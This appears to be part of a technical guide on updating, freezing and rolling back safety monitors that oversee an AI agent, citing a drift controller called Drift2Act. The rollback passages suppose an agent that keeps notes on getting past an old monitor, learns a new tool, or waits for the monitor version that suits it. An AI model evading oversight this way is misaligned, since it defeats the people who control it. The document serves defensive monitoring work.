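These tests use stored cases. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, instead use labels from recent live data to decide how a system should respond when its data change. Their controller, Drift2Act, requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate:

U = r + √(ln(π²n²/6δ) / 2n)

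Here n is the number of labels, r is the error rate among them, and δ is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong. The paper makes δ smaller at each step so that the guarantee covers the whole run. If U is at or below a threshold τ, the controller may do nothing, recalibrate, adapt slightly or ask for more labels. If U is above τ, the system sends cases to a fallback such as human review, and the controller schedules a rollback, or retraining if the last rollback was too recent.

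The experiments used image classifiers, with τ = 0.20 and labels arriving 50 steps late. These are the results on tissue images from a series of hospitals:

| Method | Steps with error above 20% | Steps to recover | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Adapt at every step | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Drift2Act without the gate | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
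| Drift2Act | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

On the other two data streams, the gate reduced unsafe steps from 11 to 1 and from 8 to 0. Part of this reduction comes from handing over cases, since the count covers only the cases the classifier decided itself. The method worked less well when labels arrived later. With a delay of 100 steps, recovery on the hospital images took 78 steps, and one step was unsafe.

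The gate needs many labels. With δ = 0.05 and a 5 percent error rate, the limit is 0.30 with 100 labels and 0.18 with 500. Even with no errors, it takes at least 173 labels to bring the limit below 0.20. The controller requested between 8 and 64 labels per step, so it could pass the gate only by pooling labels from several steps.

The overall error rate would also be a dangerous measure of a monitor's risk. If 1 percent of actions are harmful, a monitor that flags nothing has an error rate of 1 percent and easily passes the gate. The operator should apply the gate to the miss rate among harmful actions, which leaves even fewer usable labels. By the same formula, certifying a miss rate below 10 percent takes about 850 harmful cases with no misses. A one-off test would need only 29, since 0.9²⁹ is less than 0.05, but the same guarantee would not hold if the operator repeated the test every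 week.

### A release procedure

No test covers everything, so an operator has to combine several partial ones. A workable order is:

1. Save the current version before training. The copy should include the weights, rules, threshold and training data, along with a record of the agent version it was monitoring. For an activation monitor, the operator should keep that agent's weights too.
2. Test the new version on a frozen set of cases that nobody trains on, and compare it with the first version, the best one and the current one. Set a separate limit for each kind of harm.
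3. Test the same versions on a refreshed set from recent audits and newly written cases. The frozen set shows whether the monitor has lost old abilities, and the refreshed set shows whether it can handle the current agent.
4. Run the new version in shadow, scoring live actions while the current version still makes the decisions.
5. Give the new version control over a small share of low-risk work, then extend it gradually. Seeded cases in the live data can show whether it still catches known kinds of harm.

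To compare how many harmful actions the old and new versions catch in a shadow run, reviewers only need to check the actions on which the versions disagree, because actions that both flagged or both passed don't affect the difference. Suppose the versions disagree on 60 of 10,000 actions, and reviewers find 9 harmful actions among those that only the old version flagged and 3 among those that only the new one flagged. The new version therefore caught 6 fewer harmful actions. Reviewers can calculate this without knowing how many actions were harmful in total. A shadow run can't show how the agent will react to the new version's blocks, so the gradual release comes afterward.

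The operator should change the agent and the monitor one at a time, so that it is clear which of them caused any change in the alarms. Before deploying a new agent, the operator should test the existing monitor on it, update or repair the monitor if necessary, and test again. An activation monitor may have to be deployed together with its new agent, but the operator can still test the two changes separately.

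### When to freeze

Freezing stops the monitor from learning while it continues to make decisions. The operator should write down the conditions in advance, because the people who want an update released will usually find a reason to make an exception. Good reasons to freeze include:

- reviewers have fallen behind, or disagree with each other much more than usual
- somebody may be manipulating reports or labels
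- parameters keep moving although the measured error doesn't improve
- the agent has just changed, and reviewers have not yet labelled enough of its behaviour
- the alarm on total change from the anchored baseline has gone off

A frozen monitor becomes outdated. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a coding assistant trained in January lacks information about libraries released in March, and the same is true of the monitor watching it. A freeze should therefore stop only the updates. Audits and labelling have to continue, both to measure how much the monitor's performance is declining and to provide data for the next version. People can still add a narrow rule by hand after an incident.

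A freeze also needs a deadline. Suppose an update on suspect labels has a one-in-five chance of lowering detection by 10 points, an expected loss of 2 points, while a frozen monitor loses half a point a week. After four weeks, the frozen monitor has lost as much as the expected loss from the update. If the labels are still unreliable by then, the operator should reduce what the agent may do. Freezing the agent as well slows the monitor's decline, though attackers and users will keep changing.

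### When rollback makes things worse

Rollback is fast, but it restores a version of the monitor that passed its tests with an earlier agent. In the simulations that Lamaakal and colleagues used to set up their controller, rollback reduced the error rate by 4 to 6 percentage points after a change in the data, compared with 8.5 to 10.5 for retraining. Rollback cost an eighth as much as retraining, so it makes sense as a first response if the old version still works.

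Restoring an earlier version of a monitor may not restore its earlier performance, because the agent may have changed since. Suppose version 5 caught 95 percent of harmful actions when it was in use, and the current version 8 catches 88 percent. If the agent has since learned to work through a new tool, version 5 may now catch only 80 percent, and restoring it would make matters worse. Duan's results suggest that this danger is greatest for activation monitors after the agent has been fine-tuned. The operator should test saved versions on recent transcripts every month or so, to know before an emergency which are still usable.

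If the agent's update caused the problem, restoring both the agent and the monitor to versions that worked together is safer than restoring the monitor alone. The agent's memory has to be rolled back too, or the agent will still have notes on how to get past the old monitor. The operator also has to remove the bad labels from the training data, or the next update will train the monitor to make the same mistake again.

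Switching back and forth between monitor versions is itself risky, as Kim and Ng's example with two controllers shows. An agent that remembers both versions can wait for the one that suits it. Drift2Act enforces a pause of 400 steps between rollbacks and 800 between retrainings, and a monitor needs a similar minimum interval.

During that interval, or whenever no saved version passes, the operator needs a fallback that doesn't learn. It should restrict actions directly, without trying to recognise harmful ones, for example by making the agent read-only, blocking payments and deletions, and sending other consequential actions to a person. These limits don't depend on which agent is running, so they can't become outdated as a monitor can. However, human review takes time, so if the agent proposes 1,000 consequential actions a day and reviewers can check 200, the other 800 have to wait.
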